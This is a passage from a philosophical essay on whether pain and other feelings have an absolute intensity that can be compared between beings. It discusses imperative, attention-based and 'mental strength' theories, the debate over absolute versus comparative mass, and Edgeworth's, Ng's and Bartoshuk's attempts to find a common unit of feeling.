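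Each call thus came with a rule for conflicts. An "immediate" call took precedence over a "routine" one and gave way to a "flash" one. Klein and Martínez build a rule of this kind into the content of a command, which they write as a pair:

⟨*W*, ≽⟩

*W* is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could go, in which someone carries out the command. ≽ is a ranking of all possible worlds from better to worse. The ranking is needed because two different commands can have the same *W*. "Raise money for Oxfam!" may mean that any amount will do, or that more is better. Raising any amount satisfies both commands, but only under the second do worlds with more money rank higher. A command's ranking can also put satisfying another command above satisfying the command itself, as when an immediate call gives way to a flash call.

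Klein and Martínez compare the intensity of two commands, *i* and *j*, by considering cases where the commands conflict. Someone satisfies *i* at the expense of *j* by carrying out *i* and not *j*, or by carrying out *i* first. In the simplest case, *i* is more intense than *j* if both commands rank worlds where *i* is satisfied at the expense of *j* above worlds where *j* is satisfied at the expense of *i*. For example, a burnt hand hurts more than a stiff neck if both pains rank looking after the hand above looking after the neck.

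Some pairs of commands cannot conflict because the same action satisfies both. For example, a prophet and a pastor each tell a man to repent, the sooner the better, but the prophet is more serious about it. Klein and Martínez compare their commands using a third, to move his car out of a fire lane. The prophet's command ranks immediate repentance above moving the car, but under the pastor's he may move the car first. The prophet's command has the advantage over the pastor's relative to the command about the car. In their general definition, command *i* is more intense than command *j* if *i* has the advantage over *j* relative to at least one other command, and *j* never has the advantage over *i* relative to any other command.

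This definition only ranks pains by intensity, but Adam Pautz had asked about ratios. If someone has two pains in a row and the second is about twice as great, what in the two commands could make it so? Klein and Martínez reply that the second pain is twice as great because it is twice as intense, and that this intensity need not match any quantity in the world. By itself, this reply mostly repeats what Pautz wanted explained.

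Klein and Martínez's fuller answer appeals to trade-offs. Suppose that in one pain's ranking, relief is exactly as good as one dollar, and in another's, relief is exactly as good as two. If such comparisons are consistent, they say, the second pain is twice as intense. The result could depend on which good is used, because a second dollar may be worth less than the first. They allow gambles to replace the dollars, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. This answers Pautz's question about ratios within one being, provided the rankings are detailed and consistent enough.

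Klein and Martínez leave open whether pain has real ratios. People in laboratories consistently judge one pain to be some multiple of another, but they might do so when asked even if their pains could only be ranked. Klein and Martínez also doubt that anyone can judge a hunger to be twice as intense as a pain. Their model allows ratios among pains and among hungers, but only a ranking between the two. If a dog's feelings are like this, a uniform rescaling is less clear than it looks, because it assumes that pain and hunger share a unit even within one dog.

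The theory also separates intensity from urgency. An ache in the toe becomes less urgent when a bear appears, but the command it carries may be as intense as before. On Soland's theory, the sensation itself should weaken, because the bear takes attention away from the toe. The studies of distraction fit Soland's prediction better. Klein and Martínez could accept these findings by supposing that a distracting task also changes the command.

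Klein and Martínez's definition suits commands that compete for one person's obedience. It does not imply that either of the two dogs' pains is more intense, because each pain gives priority to the leg of the dog that feels it. Klein and Martínez discuss a similar conflict between the Oxfam command and an order to repaint an office. Each command ranks its own satisfaction above the other's, so there may be no fact about which is more intense.

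They do suggest that people might differ in how they weigh competing commands. One person may give pain less weight than hunger or thirst, and so discount even fairly intense pains. But that would change the person's choices, whereas a uniform rescaling would not. They also hold that how a pain feels depends entirely on its content. If both dogs' pains command the same kind of protection, with the same trade-offs against food, rest and safety, nothing in the content can make one pain hurt more.

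### The cost of carrying out a command

Kauppinen accepts that feelings contain commands but finds the priority model too demanding. Very simple creatures may have feelings, and it is hard to believe that each command they experience must refer to other commands to be mild or severe. He proposes instead that one command is more forceful than another if it requires its recipient to make a greater sacrifice.

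His example compares two military orders. One is to hold the line even if every soldier dies, and the other is to hold it if some soldiers would die but not if nearly all would. Soldiers satisfy either order by holding the line, but the orders rank the possible outcomes differently. The losses below are in units of utility.

| Outcome | Loss | Rank under "at any cost" | Rank under the limited order |
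|---|---|---|---|
| They hold the line and some die or are wounded | Up to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| They hold the line and all die | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| They give up the line and escape unharmed | 0 | 3 | 2 |

An order to hold the line whatever the losses is more forceful than an order to hold it only up to a loss of 5, because it still applies when the loss reaches 10. Kauppinen says that, similarly, a more intense feeling commands a creature to give up more of other good things. This account is simpler than comparing commands with each other, and it applies to joy as well as pain.

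Whether the theory allows a difference between the two dogs depends on how we measure what each dog would give up. Suppose each dog's pain commands it to keep its leg still even if that means missing a bowl of meat, but not if it means missing two. The two commands are equally forceful if we measure in bowls. But if a bowl gives the first dog a pleasure of 50 and the second a pleasure of 0.5, and we measure in pleasure instead, the first dog's command is a hundred times as forceful. This measurement already assumes a common unit for the dogs' pleasures, so it can't explain where such a unit comes from. Kauppinen uses "utility" as a catch-all term for how preferences rank options, and preferences don't determine the unit.

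*Improving numerical measures of human feelings* reports three studies that used money to measure pain. In all three, the new measure was much better than the usual self-report scales at distinguishing people in a more painful condition from people in a less painful one. This is good evidence that money can improve comparisons of pain between groups of people. However, the measure could not reveal a uniform rescaling of feelings, because the pleasures that money buys would shrink along with the pains.

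### Impossible or empty

Suppose the two dogs are functional duplicates. Pain takes up the same amount of attention in each dog and overrides the same goals, with the same losses. If intensity is one of these roles, the dogs' pains are equally intense by definition, and a duplicate that feels a hundredth as much is impossible.

If intensity is purely relative, saying that everything the second dog feels is a hundredth as strong doesn't describe any difference in what the dog feels. It only changes the numbers, as France did in 1960 when it introduced a new franc worth a hundred old ones. Prices and wages fell to a hundredth of their old figures, but nobody became poorer as a result.

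These conclusions depend on the definitions, and a critic may say that attention and priority only accompany felt intensity. Morales's *Mental strength*, for example, treats felt intensity as a quantity that all conscious experiences share. One can also ask a new form of Levine's question, which is why a state that takes up 60 per cent of someone's attention should hurt as much as it does. Polger and Sufka would again answer that the intensity and the attention are identical, but the studies of pain and attention would give the same results if the two merely occurred together.

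Klein and Martínez argue that a well-adapted animal needs to know what to do and how important it is to do it, and that their account of commands covers both. This is plausible, but an animal choosing between resting its leg and looking for food needs to know only which matters more. The biological argument therefore supports relative intensity, but gives no reason to think that pains have or lack a particular absolute intensity.

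### Attention and a being's own maximum

A critic can also object that even if intensity consists in attention, the theory leaves absolute intensity unexplained. Attention is limited, so it is natural to measure a pain by the share of the creature's attention it takes up. In the paper on loudness, Soland describes such quantities as running from "none" to "maximum". A mouse's worst pain might take up all the mouse's attention, and a human's worst pain all the human's. Both pains would then be at the maximum, but we could not tell from the theory whether they felt equally strong.

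Priorities have the same limitation. A call may go ahead of every other call on a village switchboard, but that does not give it the same priority as a White House call on Autovon. Comparing the two would require rules that covered both networks.

The best reply is that attention can be measured as an absolute amount as well as a share of the total. A workspace might hold a certain number of items for a certain time, and researchers could in principle measure both in the same units for a mouse and a human. The figures below are invented.

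| | Attention available | Attention taken by the pain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert human | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Same human when drowsy | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Mouse | 10 | 8 | 80% |

If intensity is the share, all three pains are equally strong, but if it is the amount, the alert human's pain is ten times as strong as the mouse's, and the theory does give absolute intensities. Soland's definition can be read the second way, because it refers to an amount of attentional processing. Burgess's definition seems closer to comparing a pain's pull with the creature's power to resist it.

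Research on hearing gives some reason to think that researchers could find a quantity in the brain to compare between people. Soland describes a brain-imaging study by Röhl and Uppenkamp (2012) in which listeners with normal hearing differed greatly in how loud the same sounds seemed. Different listeners gave similar loudness ratings to sounds spanning almost 30 decibels, about a thousandfold range in physical intensity. These differences between listeners were linked to differences in auditory cortex activity. But the study did not measure attention itself, and Soland admits not knowing how to quantify the attentional processing that the theory needs.

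Someone who gives this reply must also explain why intensity is the amount and not the share. The case of the drowsy human could possibly be used as a test. When the person becomes drowsy, the pain should halve if intensity is the amount but stay the same if it is the share. Unlike a flip of Chalmers's switch, drowsiness changes how the brain works, so the person might remember the difference and report it later. But whatever makes people drowsy may also dull pain directly or affect their memory, so the result would be hard to interpret.

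If intensity is the amount of attention, behaviour still may not show how much an animal suffers. One dog might have twice as much attention available as another, yet divide it in the same proportions and make the same choices in ordinary life. The dog with more attention would then feel everything twice as strongly. A physiologist could in principle find the difference. A functional duplicate of either dog would feel as much as the original if attention were measured by what the workspace held, but it might not if attention were measured by energy use, because a silicon workspace might hold the same items with far less energy.

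## Whether absolute intensity is a real quantity

Even a complete account of how a brain divides its attention would leave open whether its pains have an absolute strength. Suppose a woman goes to bed with a toothache of strength 20. While she sleeps, all her feelings double in strength, and so do the strengths she remembers. Her tooth hasn't changed by morning, so the toothache is now 40. But she also remembers last night's toothache as 40, so she tells her husband it's no worse. Breakfast is twice as pleasant as it would have been and the thought of the dentist twice as frightening, so she eats and puts off calling the dentist, as she would have without the doubling.

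In one thought experiment, a woman's suffering doubles in intensity overnight without changing anything she does, says or remembers. A realist about absolute intensity thinks she is suffering twice as much as last night and hasn't noticed, like the man in Chalmers's switching argument. A comparativist thinks only the ratios between experiences are real, so whether anything has happened depends on which experiences have ratios to each other. Others reject the thought experiment because they think nothing has doubled if her behavior and memories are the same.

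### One quantity for all experiences

Morales thinks that what he calls mental strength is a real quantity, and that every conscious experience has some amount of it. Its scale starts from zero, and the same quantity makes a pain intense, a mental image vivid or a sight striking. The idea goes back to David Hume, who thought that perceptions differ in their "force and liveliness".

One of Morales's arguments is that very different things can make a pain stronger. A pain in the face may be harder to ignore than an equally sharp pain in the leg, and a paper cut may be nastier than a prick of the same sharpness. Patients who catastrophise, meaning they dwell on their pain, fear the worst and feel helpless, rate their pain as more intense than other patients with similar ailments do. Ratings also fall when patients stop seeing the pain as a sign of deadly disease. Morales concludes that a pain's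 overall strength is distinct from its sharpness, its unpleasantness and the worry it causes. A mental image of a childhood home can also be strong or weak, though it can't be sharp or nasty in the way a pain is.

This argument is suggestive but not decisive. Worry might sharpen the sensation, a possibility that Morales leaves open. Or people might produce an overall rating only when asked for one. A restaurant critic can give one score for the food, service and noise together, even though no single quantity in the restaurant corresponds to it.

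His other main argument is that experiences of different kinds weaken each other. A stubbed toe makes you stop worrying about being late, and someone lost in a vivid daydream may stop noticing the room. In experiments on perception, people searching a crowded display often miss irrelevant things they would notice during an easier search. Morales argues that this interference would be hard to explain if the strength of a pain and the strength of a sight were different kinds of quantity. He also predicts that trying to picture something will relieve pain less in people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, than in vivid imaginers who try equally hard.

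But things can interfere with each other without sharing a quantity. Smoke and noise can both end a conversation, smoke by driving people out of the room and noise by drowning out their words. Limited perceptual capacity could also explain the search experiments. If the aphantasia prediction came true, it would show that the image itself, and not just the effort of forming it, relieves pain, but it would not show that images and pains have the same kind of strength.

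Morales distinguishes mental strength from attention, partly because a weak pain doesn't become excruciating when someone concentrates on it. He also distinguishes it from what the pain represents. Suppose a stubbed toe has 5 units of damage and a distracted person feels 3 units of pain. Morales argues that if distraction only made pain a less accurate measure of damage, distracted people should sometimes feel 7 units instead, but distraction generally makes pain weaker. A defender of the representational view could reply that some errors go in only one direction, just as moving a microphone away from a speaker always makes the recording quieter.

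Even if Morales is right, mental strength is not the same as suffering, because watching a thrilling film can be a strong experience too. A theory of how much someone suffers would also have to specify how much of that strength is unpleasant.

### An amount or a share

Morales explains mental strength as how much of a person's stream of consciousness an experience "takes up", which sounds like a share. If the woman's toothache takes up a fifth of her stream of consciousness and every experience in the stream doubles overnight, the toothache still takes up a fifth, so on this reading nothing has changed.

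But he also describes strength as something each experience has on its own. In his doctoral thesis, *The Strength of the Mind* (Morales Ladrón de Guevara, 2018), he compares an experience to the Flatiron Building in New York. The building once stood out on the skyline and became inconspicuous when taller buildings went up around it, but its height never changed. Similarly, a mild headache is prominent when someone is reading quietly at home, and less so during a lively conversation. If strength is like height, the overnight doubling is a real change, just as doubling the height of every building would make them all taller while leaving each one as prominent as before.

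The comparison fits badly with another of his suggestions, that it is almost as if experiences had to share a limited total of strength. New skyscrapers don't make old buildings shorter, but if experiences shared a limited total, a strong one could weaken the others. With a fixed total, the woman's feelings could all double only if her experiences had been using no more than half of it. The theory also doesn't specify whether the total is the same for a mouse as for a woman, and we would need to know that before using shares to compare their pains.

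A building's height has effects that its prominence doesn't, such as how long it takes to climb the stairs. A realist would want similar evidence that experiences have something like height. Morales Ladrón de Guevara points to an experiment by Coghill, McHaffie and Yen (2003), who applied heat of 49°C to volunteers and compared those who rated it as very painful with those who did not. Activity in the somatosensory cortex and part of the anterior cingulate cortex differed between the two groups, but activity in the thalamus and insula did not. He suggests that the first two areas might encode the strength of the pain, though he calls this highly speculative. The study is useful because it compares different people, but the activity might reflect how painful the heat was relative to each person's other pains rather than its absolute intensity.

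The word "double" is also a problem. Morales thinks mental strength is more like temperature than length, and that it probably makes no sense to call a toothache twice as strong as a headache. If so, the woman's feelings could all have become stronger overnight, but they could not have doubled. One dog's pain could still be stronger than another's, and a vet with one dose of painkiller needs to know which dog that is.

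Temperature is a poor reason for ruling out ratios, though. Temperatures don't add when things are combined, as the lengths of rods do when they are laid end to end, so pouring together two equally hot cups of tea doesn't make hotter tea. Yet 600 kelvin is twice 300 kelvin, because ratios of temperature appear in physical laws, such as the one that limits the efficiency of heat engines. Ratios of felt strength might make sense in the same way, if a good theory of feeling needed them.

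### The debate about mass

Philosophers of physics have a similar dispute about mass. Absolutists think that each body has a mass of its own, and that the mass ratios between bodies follow from these masses. Comparativists think that the ratios are basic, and that all other facts about mass depend on them. On this view, a bag of flour can still have a mass of 3 kilograms, but only because it is three times as massive as something with a mass of 1 kilogram. Shamik Dasgupta defended comparativism in *Absolutism vs Comparativism about Quantity* (2013) and restated it in *How to Be a Relationalist* (2020).

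The main argument for comparativism uses the same algebra as the argument about choices. Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, sets it out before criticising it. Suppose that every mass *m* in the world becomes 2*m*, including the mass of the standard kilogram. If we also double the size of the unit, the number for each body is

2*m* / 2 = *m*.

If every mass doubled, a change of unit would cancel the doubling, so comparing bodies on a balance could never reveal it. Comparativists add, as a principle of economy, that two descriptions differing only by such a change of unit describe the same possibility. On this principle, the doubled world is the original world described in different units, and absolute masses are unnecessary.

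Undetectability matters here because physicists posit quantities to explain what they observe. No experiment inside a smoothly moving ship shows whether the ship is moving, and this is a good reason not to believe in absolute rest. But philosophers disagree about how far such reasoning goes. Dasgupta uses a similar argument to deny that the world is ultimately made up of particular individuals, and Wörner defends such individuals in *Identifying Primitive Individuals* (2024).

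Some critics of comparativism deny that doubling all masses would be undetectable. According to *The Π-Theorem as a Guide to Quantity Symmetries*, it could stop a projectile from escaping a planet. The planet pulls with an acceleration of

*a* = *G*·*M* / *r*²,

where *M* is its mass, *r* the distance from its centre and *G* the gravitational constant. Doubling *M* doubles the pull, but the projectile's speed stays the same, so a projectile that had only just been fast enough to escape now falls back. *The (un)detectability of absolute Newtonian masses* concludes that absolute masses are detectable in at least a weak sense. Dasgupta accepts that laws stated in terms of ratios leave it open what will happen in some cases, but argues that this is not a fault in them.

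A doubling of feelings could be detected in the same way if fixed laws linked their strength to things that are not feelings, such as unfelt habits. But a doubling of masses would be undetectable if *G* also halved, since only the product *G*·*M* affects the projectile. The sensitivity *β* has the same role as *G* in the formula for noisy choices, so halving *β* would hide a doubling of feelings. Physicists have good evidence that *G* is the same everywhere, whereas nervous systems often adjust their sensitivity. The best evidence for absolute masses therefore has only a weak counterpart for feelings.

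Absolutists have another argument, which doesn't depend on detection. If one body is twice as massive as a second, and the second is three times as massive as a third, the first is always six times as massive as the third. Tricard reports an argument by Jacobs that this would be an astonishing coincidence if bodies had no masses of their own. Likewise, if a toothache is twice as strong as a headache and the headache three times as strong as an itch, the toothache should be six times as strong as the itch. If such ratios exist, this is some reason to think that each of a person's feelings has its own strength. It does not show that two people's feelings belong on one scale, because the ratios within each person would multiply in the same way even if there were no shared scale.

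Tricard adds a puzzle for comparativists. If we square every ratio, so that 2, 3 and 6 become 4, 9 and 36, the ratios still multiply correctly. The comparativists' own principle then seems to imply that a world with squared ratios is the same world, and "twice as massive" would lose its ordinary meaning. Choices between gambles can resolve the puzzle for feelings. In the earlier example, an animal gave up food worth +4 once the chance of a burn worth −10 reached 40 per cent. If the ratio between the two were squared, to 16 against 100, the animal would give up the food at 16 per cent. So if feelings guide choices as that example assumed, squaring the ratios changes what the animal does, although doubling all its feelings does not.

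### What a person can know from within

Nobody had to posit pain to explain an observation, as they did with mass. Someone with a toothache seems to know directly how much it hurts, so it may seem wrong to deny that the pain has an absolute intensity just because no instrument can detect it.

The overnight doubling shows how little this direct knowledge would include. The woman may be right both at night and in the morning when she thinks that her tooth hurts *this* much, as Sam thought about his head. But the morning pain is twice as strong and seems the same to her, so she can't learn where a pain falls on an absolute scale by attending to it. At most, she can learn that it has some strength.

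An animal that felt only one thing in its whole life, a steady pain, would be a problem for some comparativists. It would have no other experiences for the pain to be stronger or weaker than. If ratios of intensity hold only between the experiences of a single mind, the pain would have no strength and would be neither agony nor a twinge, which is hard to believe.

A comparativist could say that the pain's strength depends on how it compares with other pains the animal could have felt. But suppose a vet removes the animal's ability to feel anything worse, an ability it was never going to use. The steady pain is now the worst the animal can feel, yet it's hard to see why it should hurt more than before. The other option is to compare the pain with what other beings feel. Its strength would then depend on creatures the animal has never met, and if they all vanished, the pain might no longer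 have any strength. Comparativists about mass accept such dependence on distant things, but it is much stranger for pain.

### Ratios between minds

Comparing two dogs requires ratios between one dog's feelings and the other's. A comparativist can accept or deny that such ratios exist. The economist Vilfredo Pareto denied it. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos 1989) quotes his claim that different people's satisfactions are "heterogeneous quantities", which nobody can compare or meaningfully add. But when Pareto discussed how a collectivist state should distribute goods, he assumed that someone had solved the problem of comparing them.

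The table shows which doublings would be real changes on each view. In each case, the feelings are twice as strong as they would otherwise have been.

| Feelings that double | Realism | Ratios between minds | Ratios only within a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman's, from tonight | Real | Real | Real, if today's feelings have ratios to yesterday's |
| One woman's, throughout her life | Real | Real | Not real |
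| Every being's, for all time | Real | Not real | Not real |

A comparativist who accepts ratios between minds can say that one dog suffers a hundred times as much as another, which is all a vet or a utilitarian needs to compare them. The realist adds that every being's suffering might have been twice as great, but this possibility makes no difference to which dog should get the painkiller.

But the argument from undetectability makes this middle position hard to hold. Comparativists about mass can accept a ratio between any two bodies' masses because a balance can detect it. No such instrument compares two dogs' pains, and the dogs' choices don't reveal the ratio either. A comparativist who rejects absolute strengths because they are undetectable should therefore also reject the ratio between the dogs' pains, unless something in their brains reveals it.

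*Remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) calls Robbins's scepticism about such comparisons "a species of solipsism". Solipsists doubt that other minds exist, so the charge doesn't fit a comparativist who grants that both dogs feel pain and denies only that their pains share a scale. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) treats comparisons of well-being as part of the problem of how anyone can know another's mental states. On the comparativist's view, even someone who could read minds couldn't learn how the intensities of the dogs' pains compare, because there is no such fact.

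### The view that there is no fact of the matter

I. M. D. Little did not doubt that we can compare people's happiness. He thought it nonsense to say that a man who seemed miserable to everyone close to him might be the happiest of men. One defense of this view is that people learn the word "miserable" from how others look, talk and behave. If all of this evidence shows that a man is miserable, it's unclear what calling him happy could mean.

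The overnight doubling doesn't conflict with this. A man whose misery doubles is still miserable, and everyone who knows him is still right to say so. Little's argument applies to the doubling only if talk of feelings never means anything beyond possible behaviour and reports, which is much harder to accept. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, and occasionally the anaesthetic fails and a patient feels the operation but can't move. Suppose another drug then erases all memory of it. The patient never shows or reports any pain, but few people would say that a painkiller would have made no difference.

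A scan of the patient's brain might well have revealed the pain, so the example doesn't refute the more moderate view that differences in feeling require some difference in how the brain works. On that view, the overnight doubling could be real only if the woman's brain also worked differently afterward, for example with stronger signals.

Illusionists about consciousness, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think the brain monitors its own states and misrepresents them as having an inner feel. The woman's brain represents her toothache as equally bad on both days, and illusionists think there is no further felt strength that could have doubled.

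The obvious reply is that anyone who has felt both agony and a twinge knows that agony feels worse, and doesn't need to observe their own behavior to know it. Illusionists can agree that the two states differ greatly, since agony takes over a person's thoughts and plans and a twinge does not, but they deny that the states also differ in inner feel. Many people find this denial less certain than the feeling it is meant to explain away.

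This is a good reply to anyone who denies that some pains feel stronger than others, but it doesn't establish absolute intensity. It relies on a comparison between two pains in the same person, and doubling both would leave the contrast unchanged, so the woman with the toothache would still know just as well that agony is far worse than a twinge.

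## Attempts to find a common unit of felt intensity

Researchers have tried to base a common unit of intensity for different beings' feelings on the smallest change a person can feel, on rating scales and on brain activity. Each is useful for comparing one person's feelings, but comparing two people's feelings requires a further assumption.

### The smallest noticeable step

In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. A difference usually counts as just noticeable if people pick out the larger stimulus 75 per cent of the time, and it often has to be bigger when the stimulus is bigger. Suppose someone can just notice a 10 per cent increase in any weight, such as from 100 grams to 110 or from 1,000 grams to 1,100. Going from 100 grams to 1,000 then takes about 24 noticeable steps, and so does going from 1,000 to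 10,000. Fechner's assumption implies that both increases feel equally large.

Ten years after Jevons's book, the economist Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), applied this idea to pleasure. He wanted to answer the objection that a mathematics of feeling has no unit. In *The Hedonical Calculus*, an essay of 1879 that the book reprints, he wrote the total happiness that utilitarians should maximise as

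∫∫∫ *dp* *dn* *dt*,

where *dp* is a just perceivable increment of pleasure, *dn* is one being that can feel, and *dt* is an instant. This amounts to counting the noticeable steps of pleasure above zero for every being at every moment and adding them all up. Edgeworth called the equality of these steps "a first principle incapable of proof". He compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely if we can see no difference between them.

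He did offer an informal argument for it. Suppose a person preferred one just perceivable increment of pleasure to another. The preferred increment would have to be more pleasant, but then it would contain at least two perceivable increments, so it would not be just perceivable. This conclusion does not follow, because noticing that a pleasure has grown is different from comparing the sizes of two increases. A person might need a large change to notice any improvement in an already delicious meal, and still recognise that this change was bigger than the smallest one they could notice in a plain meal.

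Even if the argument worked, it would cover only increments that one person can compare, and nobody feels both dogs' pains. Edgeworth replied that Jevons had already accepted the same kind of difficulty by allowing people to compare their own pleasures. Edgeworth granted that people know their own increments directly and only infer other people's, but he thought that taking many measurements could make up for the inaccuracy of those inferences. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the error that comes from using a wrong unit.

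Edgeworth thought that people differ in how many steps they can feel. He said that one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if the same resources give them more pleasure, and he compared sharing out wealth to sharing out fuel among engines of different efficiency. He thought the more capable should generally get more, except in a famine. He also supposed that capacity rises with evolution. Baccini (2025) argues that Edgeworth's anti-egalitarian conclusions came from this combination of psychophysics and biology rather than from an abstract principle of justice. Counting noticeable steps could test Edgeworth's ranking, but the result would depend on his assumption that all steps are equal.

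### Ng's survey in Beijing

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has defended Edgeworth's unit and tried to use it. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, he objects to economists who say that preferences have an order but no strength. Such an economist could say that he prefers no ant bite to an ant bite, and an ant bite to being thrown into sulphuric acid, but not that the second preference is stronger than the first. Ng finds this incredible. His example is a good argument that one person's feelings differ by larger and smaller amounts. To compare different people, Ng relies on the fact that nobody is infinitely sensitive, so everyone has a smallest perceivable step.

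In *Happiness Surveys*, Ng (1996) refined the unit in two ways. A just noticeable improvement in a house matters more than one in a cup of coffee because people live in a house for years, so he added a length of time. People can also notice differences that don't affect how they feel, such as a slightly different shade of paint on a fence, so he counted only differences in happiness. He defined a "util" as a just perceivable increment of happiness lasting for a just perceivable interval.

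Ng tried this method on 41 graduate students in Beijing, after about an hour of explanation. Each student chose something they moderately liked to eat or drink and estimated how many utils one serving gave them. Ng's example was a cup of coffee that takes 50 seconds to drink. If the shortest noticeable interval is half a second, the coffee lasts 100 intervals. If the pleasure is on average twice the faintest noticeable pleasure, the coffee is worth 200 utils.

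The students' servings were worth 413 utils on average, with a standard deviation of 514. Using the serving as a unit, the students estimated that an average week contained 653 servings' worth of happiness and 398 of unhappiness. They were also asked directly for the ratio of their total happiness to their total unhappiness over the past year, and their answers averaged 1.7. Later, after going through the sources of their happiness and unhappiness one by one, they put the ratio at 1.9. About half thought the later answer was more accurate, and only a tenth preferred the earlier one.

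The similar ratios suggest that the students understood the task and answered fairly consistently. The number of utils is less informative. Ng asked the students to estimate their thresholds by introspection rather than measuring them by varying the sugar in their coffee. If one student reports 100 utils from a drink and another reports 1,000, the second may enjoy it more, notice finer differences or be guessing. Ng described the survey as exploratory. Careful experiments could remove much of the guesswork, but they would still measure only how many steps each student could distinguish, not how strong each step was.

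### Weighting people by their thresholds

Edgeworth treated the equality of steps as an axiom, but Argenziano and Gilboa derive it from a principle about how society should treat individual preferences. They start from an example of Luce's. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a drinker is indifferent between any number of grains and one grain more. If indifference always carried over from one pair to the next, the drinker would be indifferent between no sugar and a whole bowlful. Real drinkers aren't, so a realistic theory has to include a threshold. A person prefers *x* to *y* only if

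*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) > *δ*,

where *δ* is the smallest difference in utility that the person notices. The number of *δ*-sized steps between two options is then a measure of how strongly the person prefers one to the other, even when no gambles are involved.

Argenziano and Gilboa then add a principle they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods, society prefers the change exactly when that person does. It follows that if Adam can't tell the difference, the change doesn't matter to society either. A change that only just matters to Adam therefore only just matters to society, and the same is true of Eve. Since both changes are worth one threshold on society's scale, they are worth the same. For arrangements that differ by whole numbers of steps for each person, the value to society is

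*u*₀ = *c* + Σ (*δ*₀ / *δ*ᵢ)·*u*ᵢ,

where *δ*₀ is society's threshold, *δ*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are each person's threshold and utility, and *c* is a constant. Each person's weight is the inverse of their threshold, multiplied by the same *δ*₀ for everyone. Say that Adam notices differences of 2 on his scale and Eve notices differences of 0.5 on hers. A plan that gives Adam 6 and costs Eve 2 gives Adam three steps and costs Eve four, so society should reject it.

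The result fits some common moral judgements. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres to the shop and a healthy driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer parking space. The rule is less attractive when a connoisseur and a novice share a fine wine and a plain one. The connoisseur can distinguish many levels of quality between the two wines and the novice can't, so the rule gives the connoisseur the fine wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn to appreciate wine by drinking it, and that over several periods the rule may favour giving the novice some of the fine wine now. This reply doesn't apply to a novice who can't learn. It also leaves open whether the connoisseur enjoys the wine more or is only better at telling wines apart.

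Ng had earlier reached the same weights from a different principle, that society should accept a change if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that this would let society take an unnoticeable amount from one person to give a noticeable benefit to another. They find that deceptive, and Consistency avoids it by applying only when nobody else's goods change. Unnoticeable losses can add up to a noticeable one, as the grains of sugar do, so at least some of them must affect how someone feels. This undermines a possible defense of Ng, that a loss nobody notices is not a loss of happiness.

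Both principles are claims about fairness, not findings about how strong feelings are. Someone could accept them and still think that Adam's smallest noticeable pleasure is far stronger than Eve's. Argenziano and Gilboa say that "misery" and "bliss" need not mean the same for different people, because their method compares only differences in utility. However, a vet with one dose of painkiller also needs to compare differences, namely how much relief each dog would get.

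The method can't detect a uniform rescaling, because multiplying both *u* and *δ* by the same positive number changes neither the person's choices nor the ratio *u* / *δ*. This lets Argenziano and Gilboa set everyone's *δ* to 1. Doing so is harmless in a theory of choice, but it removes any difference in how strong people's smallest steps feel.

### Ten levels of agony and ten of a twinge

Suppose two dogs can each distinguish ten levels of pain above feeling nothing. For the first dog, each level is 10 units stronger than the last, and the tenth is agony. For the second, each level is only 0.1 units stronger, and the tenth is a twinge. One dose of painkiller would lower either the first dog's pain by three levels or the second dog's by four.

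| | First dog | Second dog |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable levels | 10 | 10 |
| Strength of each step | 10 | 0.1 |
| Strength of worst pain | 100 | 1 |
| Relief in steps | 3 | 4 |
| Relief in felt strength | 30 | 0.4 |

Someone who counts steps will say that both dogs' worst pains are equally bad and that the second dog should get the painkiller, even though the first dog would get 75 times as much relief when measured by felt strength.

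Counting distinguishable levels can also overstate how intense a pain is. A third dog might distinguish a hundred levels, with the hundredth as strong as the first dog's tenth. By Edgeworth's rule, its worst pain is ten times as bad as the first dog's, although the two feel equally strong. Similarly, marking a ruler in millimetres instead of centimetres adds divisions without making it longer. The number of levels a being can tell apart is its resolution, which is separate from its intensity range, and different selection pressures may have favoured an increase in each.

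Edgeworth's rule would give the right answers if every being's smallest noticeable step had the same felt strength. This might be the case because a change becomes noticeable when it stands out from the random noise in the nervous system. If that noise corresponded to the same amount of feeling in every being, the steps would be equal. But nobody has shown this, and nervous systems differ in how noisy they are. As with noisy choices, feelings and noise might also shrink together without any visible change.

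### Words that stretch

Most measurements of feeling use ratings. The Happier Lives Institute notes, in introducing its survey *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, that researchers usually assume one person's six out of ten means the same as another's. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that it is reasonable for now to treat such scales as cardinal, with a rise from 3 to 4 as large as a rise from 7 to 8. One reason is that few practical conclusions would change if this were slightly wrong. But even if two people both space their answers evenly, each point could stand for a much bigger difference in feeling for one than for the other.

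The Beijing students' answers show that people's descriptions of their happiness match their feelings only loosely. Of the 41 students, 26 described themselves as "not too happy" or "not happy". Yet when Ng asked them to compare their total happiness with their total unhappiness over the same year, 11 of these 26 said they had been more happy than unhappy.

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk, who studies taste, compares words such as "weak" and "very strong" to marks on an elastic ruler. The marks keep roughly the same relative spacing, but the ruler stretches to fit whatever people are describing. A very strong smell of roses is much weaker than a very strong headache. The ruler may also stretch differently for different people. About a quarter of people taste little or no bitterness in the chemical PROP, about half find it moderately bitter, and about a quarter, whom Bartoshuk named supertasters,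 find it intensely bitter. If people from these groups all call the strongest tastes they know "very strong", their ratings will hide part of the difference in how intensely they taste.

Bartoshuk used magnitude matching to compare taste intensity between people. In this method, people match the intensity of a taste to that of an unrelated sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. People with weak taste matched the sweetness of a cola to a tone of about 80 decibels, and supertasters matched it to one of about 90. An increase of 10 decibels roughly doubles how loud a sound seems, so the cola apparently tastes about twice as sweet to supertasters.

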